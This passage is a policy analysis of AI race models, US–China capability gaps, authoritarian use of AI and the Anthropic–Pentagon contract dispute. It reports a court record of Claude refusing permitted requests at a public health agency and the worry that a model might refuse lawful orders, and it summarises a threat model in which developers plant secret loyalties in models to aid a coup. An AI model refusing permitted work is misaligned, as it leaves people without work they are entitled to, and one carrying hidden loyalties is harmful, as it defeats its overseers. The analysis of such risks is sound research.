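Roussel and colleagues find that it can be stable for one state to pause while the other races. They model two states that each either race, at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear defeat more. In some cases, though, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. Models with two identical players, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), cannot capture this case. Two of the Roussel paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on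 superintelligence.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates how dangerous divided rules might be. In the scenario, a leader adopts various limits while a follower six months behind keeps racing and learns about safety at half the leader's rate. For the first column of results, Gan assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both sides, for example by using its AI for defence. For the second, Gan assumes that the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too.

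| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the follower stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Limits research to 5% of computing power and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months but works only for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Makes researchers use older models | 87% | 97% |
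| Slows down whenever monthly risk passes a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Restraint by the leader alone can therefore greatly reduce the risk or increase it. The last two rules raise the risk in the first column because they slow the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, and let the follower catch up then. Both rules look beneficial when the follower is left out. Amodei's proposed speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days, is similar to the rule on older models, though its effect would depend on how long the delay lasted.

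The gap between the two columns matters as much as the choice of rule. If Chinese development stayed dangerous after an American company had finished, a pause by democracies would achieve little in this model, although it would be no worse than a race. The percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts, since Gan took the main inputs from a scenario.

Most rules that governments have discussed would delay developers much less than a pause would. A month of testing before release is short compared with a lead of six months, and a developer can continue its research while the tests run. But longer waits add up. A treaty that applied Amodei's proposal to three successive generations of models would delay the leaders by six to nine months in total.

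### How far behind Chinese models are

How much time democracies could lose without giving up their lead depends on the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which people measure in very different ways. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, but its figure continued a trend that outside analysts had also seen.

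By early December the picture looked quite different. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. That score is 28 per cent below the leader's.

Much of the change came from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October to add more software engineering, scientific tasks and unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁, who works in the Chinese AI industry, still thinks the new index is fairer because it measures whether a model can do long, difficult work. If so, the earlier figures made Chinese models look closer than they were on the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk.

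Scores do not translate directly into time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. On that evidence, the democracies lead by a matter of months, though probably by more than it seemed in the summer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of strong developers, while America has three leading ones. A plan that relied on one Chinese company falling behind could therefore easily fail.

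### Chip controls and a later agreement

The lead lasts longer if the follower depends on copying. Gan assumes that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower loses that source, so if it is six months behind, it needs 12 months to catch up, compared with six if all its progress came from its own research. Whether democracies can slow down without losing their lead therefore depends on how far behind Chinese models are and how much of their progress comes from copying.

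American companies are trying to limit distillation, a form of copying in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. 祁 expects this to force Chinese developers to rely more on their own computing power, data and methods. On Gan's figures, limiting such copying may reduce the risk more than chip controls would. Halving the rate at which ideas spread lets the leader pause for about 15 months and cuts the risk to 18 per cent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, allows a pause of about 13 months and cuts the risk to 24 per cent. The comparison does not account for what each measure would cost or whether governments could carry it out.

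These measures would probably also increase enmity, which raises the risk in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The Chinese government would have less reason to join later if it saw a treaty among democracies as another way to hold it back. Members could reduce the problem by publishing their safety methods while protecting the methods that make models more capable. In Gan's model, when the follower stays dangerous until it finishes, the risk is 94 per cent if the leader pauses, but only 47 per cent if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

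An agreement with China would make a longer pause possible. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 27 per cent if both sides pause for 12 months, little better than the 29 per cent if only the leader does. But the leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months, whereas both sides can pause together for 24. That cuts the risk to 7 per cent, provided the first to finish ends the danger. If the follower stays dangerous, the risk is 79 per cent even with a joint 24-month pause, so the agreement would also have to cover what happens when the pause ends.

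China is determined to catch up now, but it might still accept an agreement. In the cooperative outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the company that is behind races to catch up, and both hold back only once it has. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But Gan finds that an agreement between near equals is harder to keep, because each has less time to respond if the other cheats. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in Gan's main example.

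A treaty that included the United States and required testing, incident reports and protection against theft would be unlikely to raise the risk of catastrophe by helping China, because it would delay members' AI development only slightly and could slow the spread of dangerous methods. A treaty that imposed a long slowdown could raise the risk. If democracies used up most of their lead before China had agreed to anything, they would have less time to work on safety, and any agreement they then negotiated with China would be harder to enforce.

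## Whether divided rules help or hinder authoritarian use of AI

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still do great harm if the owner wants to repress people. Authoritarian use means using AI to repress or spy on people, or to seize and keep unaccountable power. A dictatorship can do this, and so can a president, a general or a company inside a democracy. Common rules among democracies might weaken dictatorships but make a takeover inside a democracy easier, because they could concentrate power over AI.

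There is better evidence about how AI helps existing dictatorships than about whether it could help someone overthrow a democracy. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also became more likely to export. Nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a democracy, so the fear of a takeover from within rests on arguments about what AI would let a small group do.

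### Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei first made the case in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that democracies secure the AI supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them, until their adversaries were better off giving up the contest.

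The plan depends on how much power AI will confer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. It also argues that AI could make repression permanent, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd but a fully automated drone army might obey any order. If the essay is right, the world has a strong interest in which governments develop such AI first. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, who do not share Amodei's commercial interest in the matter, reached a similar conclusion in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), which urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

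Amodei's later essays pay more attention to abuses by democracies themselves. The central demand of the January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", according to The Decoder, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The June essay turns this into a condition of membership. Coalition members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home:

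- Autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts and senior officers, and governments could not use them domestically.
- Agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying people's data in bulk from companies.
- Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice as capable as the government's own.

With these conditions, the coalition would reduce both dangers. But Amodei also wants each country to keep "full authority over its own affairs" and does not say who would judge whether a member had met the conditions. The United States would not meet them today because, by Amodei's account, American law still allows the bulk purchase of data.

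Pax Silica, the coalition that Washington has actually built, has no such conditions, and its members include two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States should export computing power, "just not to China", which would leave many authoritarian customers. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended seeking Gulf investment while admitting that it would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic two months later. A repression clause would be hard to keep in any coalition whose members wanted Gulf money and energy.

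### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered the 2024 essay within days. *The Hopium Wars* argues that if the West tries to win, China will do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark thinks the race to artificial general intelligence is a "suicide race" that both sides lose, unlike an ordinary arms race, because someone will probably build the technology before anyone knows how to control it.

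Tegmark proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards, but they could not deploy general intelligence until they showed that it was controllable. The United States and China would then have reasons to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. The plan requires no coalition against China, but the American and Chinese governments would have to see the danger in much the same way.

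Part of this criticism is out of date, because Amodei now wants to slow frontier AI development. His September 2026 essay called for this and also urged the United States to refuse China both advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Beijing dismissed the plan, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). That response supports Tegmark's prediction that China will treat the plan as an attempt to defeat it, whatever pace the democracies choose.

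Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. This objection is fair for a lead of a few months, roughly what the United States has now, but weaker for the three-year lead Amodei describes.

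Amodei and Tegmark disagree largely about which disaster is more likely and which is worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race carries a 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI and a 5 per cent chance of lasting dictatorship, and that restraint reverses the two figures. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would have no reason to prefer either course. Someone who thinks a dictatorship might one day fall, but that humans would never regain control of AI, should choose restraint.

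### What buyers of surveillance technology want

Chinese companies are the largest exporters of AI surveillance, but democracies both sell and use it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies had supplied such technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. He also found it in use in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies, though rich countries can afford more of it and these figures include uses that are not abusive. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance tools to China.

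In a 2023 paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, particularly in years when they faced unrest. The researchers found no such pattern in American exports. The timing suggests that many of these governments sought out the technology as a means of control.

A shared democratic standard would do little to change such buyers' minds. It could stop companies in democracies from supplying them, which is worth doing for its own sake, but China would still sell. In 2023, the United States and about two dozen other governments agreed on a voluntary code to consider human rights when licensing exports of surveillance technology. The code leaves each licence to national authorities and sets no penalty for ignoring it. A treaty could at least commit members to refuse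 the same sales, so that a French company did not pick up a contract that an American one had turned down.

Buyers who want safer streets or a cheap phone network are easier to influence. When the United States campaigned against the Chinese company Huawei's 5G equipment, Britain decided in 2020 to remove it by the end of 2027, and several other allies imposed restrictions. Many African and Latin American countries kept buying it because it was cheaper and often came with Chinese loans. An AI standard set by democracies would probably divide buyers in the same way unless those democracies also offered financing.

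### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models spread without any contract between governments. Researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere calculated that Chinese models made up 17 per cent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at about 16 per cent. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the chatbot market in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, where American services are largely unavailable. It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

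Popularity is weak evidence of authoritarian influence, because most users want a capable model that is free. But the models can carry political content. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but any user can easily confirm the general tendency by asking about Tiananmen Square. Users can also remove much of the bias. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one DeepSeek model to answer questions the Chinese version avoided.

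A hidden instruction in a model would be harder to find than open censorship, but a shared standard could help people find it. If several democracies jointly examined popular Chinese models and published the results, a ministry in Nairobi could use them without paying for its own laboratory. But a treaty that stopped developers in democracies from publishing strong open models would lead many users to switch to Chinese ones, unless China accepted the same limit.

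### One authority as a prize

The strongest case for keeping rules divided concerns takeovers from within. Someone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could have AI systems built to obey whoever is in charge. A developer could plant secret loyalties, so that systems sold to the army or the civil service served someone else when it mattered. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack.

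A central authority that ran the democracies' most capable AI would be exposed to all three. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to build strong checks into any such project. If several developers in several countries built the AI instead, a group that captured one developer would still face the others.

The US government already has much of this power. In June 2026, its action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took them offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, said the curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). Even if that was the only reason, other countries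 had no say in the decision.

The episode also casts doubt on how much protection separate jurisdictions offer. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a faction that captured the US executive branch could control most frontier AI without a treaty. Canadian or French rules would hardly slow it down. The most important checks are US courts, Congress, the states and competing US companies.

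The effect of a common regime therefore depends on which powers the members share. Pooling models and computing power creates something worth capturing, while sharing the power to inspect models and raise objections adds people outside any one government who might notice a secret loyalty. The power to block a model falls between the two, because a captured regulator could use it against a company that refused to cooperate. In his June essay, Amodei proposes limiting that power to four named risks and demands protection against political favouritism.

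Most of Forethought's safeguards do not need a treaty. The table lists the main ones, with a judgement about what an agreement between states would add.

| Safeguard | Who could adopt it alone | What an international agreement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to refuse to help with a coup | Any developer, or its government by law | The same rule for competitors |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | The government where the developer is based | Access for countries that import the models |
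| Protect models from theft and tampering | Developers and their governments | A minimum level of security at sites abroad |
| Give several institutions access to the best AI | Any government that hosts a leading developer | Guaranteed access for allies |
| Limit how much military AI one person can command, and buy it from several suppliers | Each government | Mutual assurance, if the treaty covers defence |
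| Avoid a single AI project, or build checks into it | Each government, for a national project | Essential for a joint project |

An agreement would probably add most through audits. Nearly every democracy imports its frontier AI, and an importing government cannot examine a model's training unless the developer or the exporting state allows it. A Norwegian defence ministry using an American model has to trust that nobody at the developer or in the US government has trained it to obey someone else.

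### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

These questions arose in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

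On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law compelling it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day, a senior Pentagon official who had described Anthropic as hostile emailed Amodei a draft contract, commenting that "we are very close here".

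The government argues that it, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. It also argues that an army cannot easily plan around a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. The official said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it for permission whenever it needed an exception. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. On this view, the restrictions added only a private company's veto. Thayer (2026), who also supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that "operational uncertainty" arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

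Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch, but it objected to the punishment. It told the courts that the government had retaliated against it for its public views and misused a law about sabotage.

The two courts that ruled on the merits disagreed, partly because they were applying different laws:

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
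|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system | Section 4713, on the risk that "any person" may do so or otherwise manipulate it |
| Result | Illegal | Legal, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The government acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
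| The risk | No evidence that Anthropic would or could sabotage a deployed model | Built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing government tasks |

The government stresses that the designations are separate actions under different statutes (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). That could explain why the courts assessed the risk differently, but it hardly explains why they disagreed about the motive.

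The facts about control favour Anthropic. The California court found that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that it had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. That court's record included one case of refused requests, at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix it. But the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also relied on an argument that is harder to dismiss, that Anthropic trains values into Claude, so the model itself might refuse a lawful order in a way that neither side predicted. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. However, the government had conceded in California that Claude was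 no riskier than any other model of its kind, which weakens this argument.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

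### What a treaty would have changed

A treaty that exempted national security would have changed very little. Even if the Council of Europe's convention had been in force and the United States had ratified it, its exemptions for defence and national security would have excluded autonomous weapons and let the United States leave out most of the surveillance at issue.

A treaty without the carve-out could have settled most of the argument about the contract. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", so what the clause permitted depended on the law. If a treaty and an American statute had banned bulk surveillance of citizens and lethal strikes without human authorisation, the clause would have excluded both. Anthropic would have had less reason to insist on its own wording, and no private company would have held a veto. If the Pentagon meant what its spokesman said, such a law would have barred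 little that it wanted to do. But the administration will probably oppose even opening talks on autonomous weapons, so a treaty without the carve-out is much less likely than one with it.

A rule that applied to every supplier would also have mattered more than one company's refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said it had secured safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Whichever of them was right, a government with several suppliers can usually find one that will accept its terms. Buying from several companies, as Forethought advises, protects against a secret loyalty in one of them, but it also makes each company's limits easier to avoid.

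No treaty clause described so far would have protected Anthropic from retaliation. Only American judges could have done that, and their rulings so far conflict. A common regime could have made the punishment worse. If the democracies had shared a list of untrusted suppliers, as a bloc built around supply-chain security might, Hegseth's decision could also have shut Anthropic out of defence work in Britain, Canada and Japan. A shared list would be safer if each member reviewed the evidence and decided for itself whether to exclude a company.
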